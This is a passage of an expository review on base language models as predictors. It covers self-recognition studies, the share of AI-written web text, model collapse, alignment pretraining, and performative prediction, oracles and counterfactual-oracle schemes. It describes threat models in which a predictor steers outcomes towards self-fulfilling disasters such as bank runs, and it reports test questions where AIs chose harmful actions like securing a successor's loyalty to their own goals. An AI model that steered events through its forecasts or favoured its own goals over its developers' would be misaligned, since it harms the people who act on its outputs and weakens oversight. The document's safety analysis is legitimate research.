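| 1 | 33% | 8% |
| 3 | 67% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 89% | 0.1% |

Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of 20 rounds under each rule. When choices counted as evidence, the agent settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs, and in one of these it played that machine 19 times. When choices were treated as interventions, the agent was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

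A base model can't easily learn the second rule from an archive. Ortega and colleagues propose a training method in which the model makes its own choice, an expert in the same situation then reveals the right one, and the loss depends on the probability the model gave to the expert's choice. An archive has no expert to ask. If the model opens box 2 where the recorded expert opened box 1, the record doesn't include what would have happened next. Adding records doesn't help, because the expert opened box 2 only when the prize was there. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues considered this an open problem.

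The error should be small when the prompt already reveals most of the hidden state. For example, if the prompt includes yesterday's rain gauge reading, drawing "Yes" adds almost no error.

### A model that predicts itself

A model might also correctly infer that it wrote the text it is reading, and then any continuation would count as a correct prediction. Hubinger and colleagues say the model could infer this explicitly, by recognising its own text, or implicitly, when its own authorship is a likely explanation for an odd prompt.

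A little algebra shows how sure the model would have to be. Suppose it gives probability w to being the source of a weather report, and probability 1 − w to a human reporter who would write "rain" with probability h. A consistent prediction q has to satisfy

q = wq + (1 − w)h

If w is less than 1, the only solution is q = h. With h at 69%, the prediction stays at 69% even if the model is 90% sure that it is the author. If w equals 1, the equation becomes q = q, and every number satisfies it. But a real model probably wouldn't solve this equation. It would have to estimate its own next output, and with w at 0.99, that estimate would get 99% of the weight in its prediction, even if it was inaccurate. So the danger could arise before the model is certain that it is the author.

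Hubinger and colleagues expect this problem only if a model is better at recognising its own text than at writing realistic text. They suspect that recognition is usually easier, but accept that it may be harder for some problems. As with prompts, they are more hopeful about a model that recognises its own text and still predicts what would follow if that text were on the web. Pretraining gives little reason to expect either behaviour, because a model's own output is not in its training data.

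One of their examples uses text-davinci-002, the further-trained version of GPT-3.5 that they also asked about newspaper articles. They gave it the heading "The future of AI" and always took the most probable token, which produced a bland essay about jobs and the misuse of technology. When they added "This article was written by" after the essay, the model continued with "an AI writer". When they put the same words directly under the heading, without the essay, it continued with the name Sophia.

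Hubinger and colleagues infer that by the end of the essay, the model assigned most of its probability to an AI author. They suggest that the essay may have read like machine-written text, or that such a line at the end of an article may be typical of AI authors. They also caution that the model's further training may have biased it towards calling itself an AI. When they later tried to reproduce their samples, the outputs had changed. Even if the model did attribute the essay to an AI, that is different from recognising the essay as its own.

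### Whether models recognise their own text

Tests of whether chat assistants can recognise their own writing have given conflicting results. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that language models can, to some extent, tell their own outputs from those of people and other models, and that fine-tuning can make them very good at it. The models that recognised their own text better also tended to prefer it. But in *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024), Davidson, Surkov and colleagues found no consistent self-recognition in ten leading models, which seemed to pick the answer they rated best, regardless of who wrote it. *Know Thyself?* (2025) found that models did little better than chance at identifying which of ten models wrote a text.

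Base models have done worse. Ackerman and Panickssery, in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024), report that the Llama 3 base model could barely, if at all, distinguish its own text or the chat version's from human text. When the texts differed in length, the base model tended to wrongly pick the shorter one as its own, while the chat version correctly picked the longer one. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that a model needs earlier exposure to its own text to recognise it. However, a base model answers such a question with text that might follow it on a web page, so a wrong answer is weak evidence about what the model represents.

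Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of a model's next-token predictions instead of asking the model questions. The model read text it had written and text written by other models. Each of five chat models had lower entropy on its own text than on any other model's. The gap was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats (0.14 to 0.58 bits) at about 70 billion.

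Asvin G. and Lindsey also compared the base version of OLMo 3 32B with later stages of its training. The base model showed essentially no gap between its own text and that of other models. After training on example conversations, a gap appeared, but only when the text was in the assistant's part. Training on preferences between answers extended the gap to other formats. Neither stage trained the model on text it was generating at the time, so they can't fully explain why the gap appeared.

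A base model does react to one feature of generated text, its predictability. Users often sample at a low "temperature", which favours the most probable tokens, so the text contains fewer surprises than ordinary writing. At a temperature of 0.5, for instance, probabilities of 60% and 40% become 69% and 31%. When Asvin G. and Lindsey sampled from the Llama 3.1 70B base model at a low temperature, the entropy of its predictions fell as the text went on. At the normal temperature, it stayed roughly flat.

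A model could respond to unusually predictable text without identifying its author, so this isn't self-recognition. It does show a feedback loop in generation, since predictable tokens make the next predictions more confident. There is little sign so far that base models attribute text to themselves, but the tested models are well behind the best current ones, and the effect in chat models grew with model size.

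### How much of the web is machine-written

Whether or not a model recognises itself, the probability it assigns to an AI author should depend on how much AI text its training data contain. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated the amount of AI text in Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that many developers use. They sampled 5.1 million pages collected between January 2019 and August 2026, and corrected for human pages that their detectors wrongly flagged and AI pages that the detectors missed.

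Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) used the same archive but reported the share of pages that a detector flagged, without this correction. Two other estimates cover only new material. One is from a study by Dolezal and colleagues, described in The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*, and the other is from Graphite, a search-marketing firm, as reported by Search Engine Journal.

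| Estimate | Pages covered | Date | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages | August 2026 | About 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only | August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Pew Research Center | English | July 2026 | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | English, published since ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites | Mid-2025 | About 35% |
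| Graphite | New English articles, mainly AI-written | Early 2026 | 49.9% |

Most of these figures include pages that a person wrote and an AI edited. The gap between 10% and 32.8% is surprisingly large given that both studies took English pages from the same archive and used the same main detector. Missed AI pages could explain the whole gap only if the detector caught about 30% of AI pages. Differences in which pages and scores the studies counted probably matter too. Visokay and colleagues, for example, left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text.

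The share of AI text in a training set may differ from its share on the web, because developers filter and reweight what they collect. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5% of pages from the least connected websites, 11.6% of pages from the most connected, and about 6% of pages on .edu and .gov sites. A filter that favours well-known sites would therefore remove much of the AI text.

As the share of AI-written pages in the training data rises, the same text becomes more likely to have an AI author. Suppose a phrase is ten times as common in AI text as in human text. If 1% of the training pages are AI-written, a page with that phrase has a 9% chance of being one of them. If 33% are, the chance is 83%. A new base model could therefore attribute its own output to an AI simply because it was trained on more recent web pages.

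AI text also changes what the record contains. The Decoder reports that the AI pages in the study by Dolezal and colleagues were much more positive in tone and 33% more similar to one another in meaning than human pages. The researchers found no rise in false statements, but they checked the claims on only about 250 websites.

### Training on the output of earlier models

If developers train each new model only on text from the previous one, errors build up. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three sources of error: a finite sample, a model that can't express the true distribution, and a training procedure that doesn't find the best version of the model. A finite sample alone can cause damage. Suppose one of 1,000 documents is about hail, and a perfect model of this collection generates 1,000 new ones. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions hail. If so,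 a next model trained only on the new documents can't recover the subject.

Shumailov and colleagues drew attention to this process, called model collapse, in 2024. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) summarises the result as a loss of diversity and of the rare parts of the distribution. Gerstgrasser and colleagues pointed out, also in 2024, that the outcome can be very different if developers keep the old data and add the new text to it.

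The contrast is easy to see with a single number, such as the town's average rainfall. Each generation estimates the average, then produces a new batch of readings scattered around that estimate. Let the first estimate have an error variance of v. If each batch replaces the last one, every generation adds another v. If the batches accumulate, the kth batch is only 1/k of the data and adds v/k². After n generations, the variances are

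replacing: v + v + … + v = nv

accumulating: v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < 1.65v

If each batch replaces the last, the error variance after 100 generations is 100 times the original, but if the batches accumulate, it is only 1.63 times the original. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves a similar result for linear regression, where with probability one the error grows without limit under replacement and the model avoids collapse under accumulation.

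In later work, *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* notes that accumulation is safe only under certain regularity assumptions, and that biased selection of samples can speed up collapse. According to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), some researchers argue that accumulation only delays collapse. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) studies data from a bell curve and gives a condition on how the share of generated data may change from round to round. If the condition holds, the estimates still converge on the truth.

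The web is closer to the accumulation case than to the replacement case, because new pages join old ones. But some pages disappear, and filters remove others. The proofs concern models much simpler than a Transformer, so they show which features of the data matter but not when a language model would collapse.

Avoiding collapse also doesn't make generated text informative. Suppose a model trained on the town newspaper fills 1,000 web pages with the statement that it rains on 69% of days. The next model is trained on 1,000 pages that agree, but all of them derive from the same 260 reports. This repeats the two-box mistake across two generations of models. Ortega and colleagues warned in 2021 that a model retrained on its own text would only confirm its delusions.

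### Pretraining on text about AI

People also write about AI, which gives a model evidence about how an AI author would write. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on ordinary web data and another on data with most text about AI removed. Two more had ordinary data plus about 1% invented documents, such as news stories and film plots, written by other language models. AIs behaved badly in one model's invented documents and well in the other's.

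The test had 4,174 questions, each describing the model as an AI assistant and offering it two actions. In one question, the model could make its successor loyal either to its developers' specification or to its own goals. Of the questions, 2,671 came from articles and similar sources, and the invented documents covered situations like the ones in them. The other 1,503 came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents for them. The table shows how often the base models chose the harmful action.

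| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The drop to 9% is large, and the similar drop on the textbook questions means the model did more than repeat answers to situations it had read about. The evidence for the opposite effect is much weaker. Choosing at random would give 50%, so a score of 51% doesn't show a preference for harmful actions. The added documents also made no difference on the textbook questions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions, so the well-behaved options may share wording that a model of strings could learn to favour. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once because of the cost.

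Part of the effect survived further training as an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with documents about well-behaved AIs chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. The model trained with documents about badly behaved AIs also chose it less often than the ordinary model, the opposite of what a simple self-fulfilling effect would produce. Tice and colleagues suggest that earlier exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to remove in later training.

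These results fit the author view well. On that view, the documents change how the model predicts a character called an AI assistant will behave, and the prompt assigns the model that character. This doesn't require the model to recognise itself. If a prompt doesn't mention AI, the documents should matter only once the model attributes the text to an AI, as text-davinci-002 seemed to do by the end of its essay.

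## When a prediction changes what it predicts

People sometimes act on what a model writes, so its output can change events as well as text. Suppose a town's newspaper prints a model's estimate of the risk that the local bank will fail this year. If the estimate is below 50%, most savers keep their money in the bank, and the bank has a 20% chance of failing. If the estimate is 50% or higher, so many savers withdraw their money that the bank has a 95% chance of failing.

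Let p be the announced risk and f(p) the actual risk once people have reacted to the announcement. A prediction is a fixed point if

f(p) = p

which means that it is still accurate after people have heard it. The bank has two fixed points, 20% and 95%. A forecaster could announce either and be right, but the two announcements would not score equally well.

| Announced risk | Actual risk | Expected squared error | Expected log loss |
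|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.72 bits |
| 50% | 95% | 0.25 | 1 bit |
| 95% | 95% | 0.0475 | 0.29 bits |

A predictor that chose its announcement for accuracy would announce 95%, making the bank almost certain to fail. It would do this even with no stake in the bank, because an almost certain failure is easier to predict than one with a one-in-five chance. Treutlein and Hudson's *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* proves more generally that if a score treats both outcomes alike, as squared error and log loss do, the fixed point further from 50% always scores better.

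Some situations have no fixed point. Suppose a regulator steps in if the printed risk is at least 50%, which cuts the bank's probability of failing from 60% to 10%. Then no printed risk would be accurate once people had read it. A fixed point always exists if the actual risk changes without sudden jumps as the printed risk changes.

*Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, argues that a forecast has to become common knowledge before it can organise people's behaviour. A forecast can also prevent the outcome it predicts, for example if a candidate's supporters stay at home because victory looks certain. It is hard to measure how strongly real forecasts affect events. According to the paper, separating a forecast's effect from that of other news would take natural experiments, or statistical methods that researchers don't yet have.

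### Why the best-scoring forecast can be wrong

Machine learning researchers call this performative prediction, a term from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020). In one of the paper's examples, a lender predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two standards for a model. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss on the data that follow from its own use, compared with other models tested on those same data. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is tested on the data that would follow from its own use. The standards can disagree, as a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast shows. With convenient numbers, the probability of heads is

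f(p) = 0.6 + 0.2p

| | Announced chance of heads | Actual chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The optimal announcement is wrong by almost 7 percentage points. It makes heads slightly more likely, though, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict, which improves the score by more than the inaccuracy worsens it. The best announcement under log loss is also inaccurate, at about 81% when the actual chance is 76%. This doesn't happen in the bank example because the actual risk is constant on each side of 50%, so the best-scoring announcement is a fixed point.

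Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the coin is not a special case. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster who can't affect the outcome gets the best expected score only by reporting their real belief. Squared error and log loss are both strictly proper. For every such rule, there is a situation with a single fixed point in which some other announcement scores better. The researchers also prove that if the link between announcement and outcome is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring announcement is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside announcements that rule out some outcome completely.

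They then simulated 948 random situations, each with five possible outcomes, and scored announcements by squared error. On average, the best-scoring announcement was 0.10 away from the true probabilities, about the same distance as moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another.

Treutlein and Hudson explain the incentive by comparing the forecaster to a trader who already holds many bets on an outcome. If buying one more bet at a small loss makes the outcome more likely, the rise in the value of the trader's other bets can cover that loss. The price at which the trader stops buying then no longer shows what the trader believes.

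A better scoring rule can fix this only in part. For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues find rules that make the error as small as one likes. But these rules must reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained with one might predict badly where the reward is small. For three or more outcomes, no rule can reduce the error below a limit that depends on how much influence the forecaster has. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, so the two-outcome solution would not apply.

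Stability doesn't guarantee a good result either. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which methods that look for stable models reach the highest possible performative loss. An accurate record is also poor evidence that a forecaster is harmless. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape the data while making predictions that no efficient test could distinguish from the true outcomes. If a newspaper announced a 95% risk of failure for every bank in a town, the announcements would cause nearly all of them to fail, and the newspaper would have an excellent record.

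### What pretraining teaches about influence

Developers pretrain a base model on documents that already exist. Whatever probability the model gives to the word "failed" in an old report about a bank, the report stays the same. In training, then, f(p) equals some number q that doesn't depend on p, and two quite different rules give the same answer:

report the estimated probability: p = q

choose the announcement with the best expected score, counting its effects: p = q

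The rules come apart only when someone publishes the model's predictions and people react.

Hubinger and colleagues conclude that training on historical data neither rewards nor penalises a model for taking its own influence into account. No training document shows the model's prediction affecting an outcome, and none shows a case where it should have had an effect but didn't. How the model behaves when its predictions affect outcomes therefore depends on how it generalises. They think it might well consider its influence, because the training text includes examples of people, and perhaps earlier models, reasoning about the effects of their own forecasts.

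Such a model could stop the reasoning after a few steps, or start from some assumption about what it will predict. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about a model that looks for a self-consistent prediction and prefers the one that is easiest to get right. They point out that highly predictable worlds are often bad, since living people are harder to predict than dead ones. People can also have a reason to help fulfil a prediction of disaster. A saver who reads that the risk is 95% is better off withdrawing their money, even though all the savers would be better off if none of them did.

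Treutlein and Hudson argue against this worry in a later post, *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. A model trained on historical data may learn to match its predictions to its beliefs without learning to choose among outcomes, because doing so never lowered its loss. If such a model knows that people will read its prediction, it may revise its belief, then revise the prediction to match, and so on. This process can settle only at a fixed point, and where it starts determines which one it reaches, regardless of how well each would score.

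Oesterheld and colleagues give an example with a smoother bank, where the risk of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

and the fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. The table shows what happens if each new prediction equals the risk that the previous one produced.

| Revisions | Starting at 50% | Starting at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% |
| 5 | 32% | 80% |
| 10 | 12% | 88% |

Any starting point below 60% leads towards 10%, and any above 60% leads towards 90%. This method is safer than always picking the most predictable outcome, but it can still end in a bank run.

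Retraining can produce the same sequence without any reasoning inside the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field's basic process as a loop in which developers optimise a model and its deployment then changes the data. Successive base models fit this pattern if people act on one model's forecasts and the next model trains on reports of the results.

*Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* also mentions a way the incentive can return. Developers often try many versions of a training procedure and keep the best. If they judge each version by its total loss over a period when its predictions influence the data, they will favour versions that steer outcomes. This does not happen when they test on a fixed archive.

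In another post, *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, the same two researchers add an argument from simplicity. Both rules require the model to estimate the probabilities, but the score-maximising rule then needs a further calculation that makes no difference in training. Training might therefore favour plain reporting.

Training discourages a model from steering a document towards text that is easier to predict. Suppose half the pages in an archive quote a risk of 20% and half quote 95%, and each page then gives the outcome. The outcome is easier to predict after "95%". But if a model gave "95%" a probability of 80% in order to generate easier pages, its average loss on that figure would be 1.32 bits, compared with 1 bit if it gave each figure a probability of 50%. Its loss on the outcomes would not fall, because the outcomes printed in the archive would be no easier to predict. A base model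 is therefore unlikely to steer ordinary text towards easy endings, though this penalty doesn't apply to influence through readers outside the document.

How much that outside influence matters depends on what the model is predicting. On the author view, a forecast in the model's output is the imagined writer's. A central banker who knows that a warning can start a bank run may play down the risk, and a model continuing the banker's speech should do the same. If the model is predicting a page from a counterfactual present, its output cannot affect that page. The model itself chooses between fixed points only if it predicts pages from the real future and expects its output to help shape them.

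### Predictions that nobody reads

An oracle, in this literature, is an AI system that only answers questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle, which answers as if nobody would ever read the answer. On a small, random share of occasions, which they call erasures, the system hides the answer from everyone. An automatic process waits for the outcome and scores the hidden answer. On all other occasions people read the answer, but the oracle gets no reward whatever happens:

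reward = score, if nobody reads the answer

reward = 0, if people read it

The oracle does best by predicting what would happen if its answer stayed hidden. If savers who read no forecast behave like those who read a low one, the oracle will forecast a 20% risk for the bank, and the risk will still be 20% after savers read the forecast.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network, not a language model, to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people saw a forecast, the company's profit was the sum of 70% of what it would otherwise have earned and 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 with no forecast therefore earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero on forecasts that people didn't see, but not on forecasts that they did.

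A counterfactual answer may still be more useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want warnings that prevent the danger, and preventing it makes the warnings false. It also proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the system uses for planning, so nobody has to hide real answers.

The main objection is that people rarely leave an important question unanswered. If an answer is hidden, they may ask again or consult a different system. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle, because the first might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

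Two rival companies could cause the same problem unintentionally if each asks its own counterfactual oracle about the bank. Each oracle's prediction leaves out the effect of its own announcement but accounts for savers reading the other's. If each predicts that the other will announce 95%, both will announce 95% and be right, but if each predicts that the other will announce 20%, both will announce 20%. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* concludes that fixed points can re-emerge from a group of oracles even if each one's predictions leave out its own influence.

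A pretrained model poses a further difficulty because its training includes no erasures, so a user would have to describe one in a prompt. Hubinger and colleagues note that people seldom ignore a powerful predictor, so such a prompt might lead a model to predict a world where something has gone badly wrong, such as a hostile AI already being in control. They suggest a prompt in which people agreed beforehand to let a random number generator decide whether to look, and the generator then produced the unlikely number that meant not looking. But the prompt is only a report of that number, and the model could give weight to the possibility that someone tampered with the generator. People in the predicted world might also conclude from the unlikely number that they live in a simulation, and behave differently.

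### Predicting only the past

A prediction can't cause something that has already happened. Users could therefore limit their questions to the period between the end of a model's training data and when it was built, or to an invented past in which events went differently.

Hubinger and colleagues see more promise in invented pasts, because a user could choose one that makes other powerful AI systems unlikely and then let that history run for many years. But the model has learned from its training data what really happened, and that knowledge may shift its predictions back towards real events. Asking about the recent past avoids this problem but greatly limits what a user can ask.

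Both versions face the objection that a model's existence is evidence about the world. Suppose that when the data end, funding for large AI models is equally likely to grow or to collapse. Developers go on to build a model like this one in 90% of the cases where funding grows and 10% of the cases where it collapses. A model that takes account of its own existence should then give growth a probability of

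(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

Its size, its design and the amount of text it trained on could tell it more.

This reasoning is sound for the real past and should improve the prediction, but it could defeat the purpose of an invented one. If a user describes a world where funding collapsed and nobody built large models, the model might treat its own existence as a fact that every prediction has to fit. It could then continue the story with a sudden recovery in funding and the construction of a model like itself, so that the predicted world again contains a predictor whose announcements people read.

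A model might favour self-fulfilling answers even when predicting the recent past. It may lack information about how long it took to build, so its predictions could assume that it existed earlier than it did. They might also assume that similar models already exist and make much the same predictions. The model could then use its own answer as a guide to theirs, and favour an answer that would come true if all of them gave it.

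These problems arise only if a model knows what it is and uses that knowledge when it predicts documents. Hubinger and colleagues find this especially worrying because a model that predicts itself is what users are trying to avoid. But they are describing what such a model might do, and no one has observed this behaviour in a base model.

### Indifference to consequences

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes the most direct remedy, an oracle that ignores the consequences of its prediction when choosing it. The paper calls this property consequence-blindness. Such an oracle treats the rest of the world as fixed, so there is one correct prediction and the oracle gains nothing by steering the outcome.

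Nobody knows how to train an oracle to ignore its influence on what it predicts. An oracle that ignores its influence and one that exploits it have the same loss on historical data. A prediction can also influence events through many channels. Readers may respond to it, other AI systems may anticipate it, and it may affect which questions people ask next. If a definition of influence misses a channel, the oracle still has an incentive to exploit that channel.

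An oracle may arrive at a fixed point even if it is unaware of its own influence. It could know that a certain computer is about to publish a forecast without realizing that it is that computer. To predict the bank's fate, it would then have to predict the computer's forecast, which itself depends on a prediction of that forecast, without end. One proposed way to end this regress is to have the oracle imagine that a much simpler predictor makes the announcement. If the simple predictor announces a 30% risk of failure, the oracle predicts 20%. If the simple predictor announces 60%, the oracle predicts 95%, and the bank will probably fail once the newspaper prints that figure. Whoever chooses the simple predictor can therefore determine whether the bank fails, even though the oracle aims at neither result.

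The surest way to remove fixed points would be to predict a world in which no such predictors can exist. Hubinger and colleagues similarly think users will probably need to condition on worlds without any powerful AI. But the predicted world may differ too much from ours to be informative. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* notes that such predictions might still produce useful research, but would be little help to someone deciding on policy towards AI. A reader of the post proposed a milder alternative, which is to predict a world where oracles exist but nobody can ever read their predictions.

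### Testing a base model

A brief search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that tests whether a base model takes its own influence into account. The evidence above consists of proofs, simulations of ideal forecasters and one small network that predicted imaginary profits.

A test could start with a long record of invented banks. Half the entries would announce a 20% risk of failure and half a 95% risk, and the banks would fail at the announced rates. The prompt would then include a statement that a language model will produce the next figure and that savers will read it. A model that only continues the record should give each figure about half the time, while one that steers towards predictable outcomes should give 95% more often.

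Writers may simply like alarming numbers, so the researchers would need a second record in which the fixed points are 5% and 80%. Steering should favour the lower figure in that record, whereas a preference for alarming numbers would still favour the higher one. The researchers could also compare each result with a version in which the figure stays in a sealed envelope.

If the model showed no preference, that would be only slightly reassuring, because it might not have connected the language model in the prompt with itself. Base models have shown little sign of recognising even their own text.
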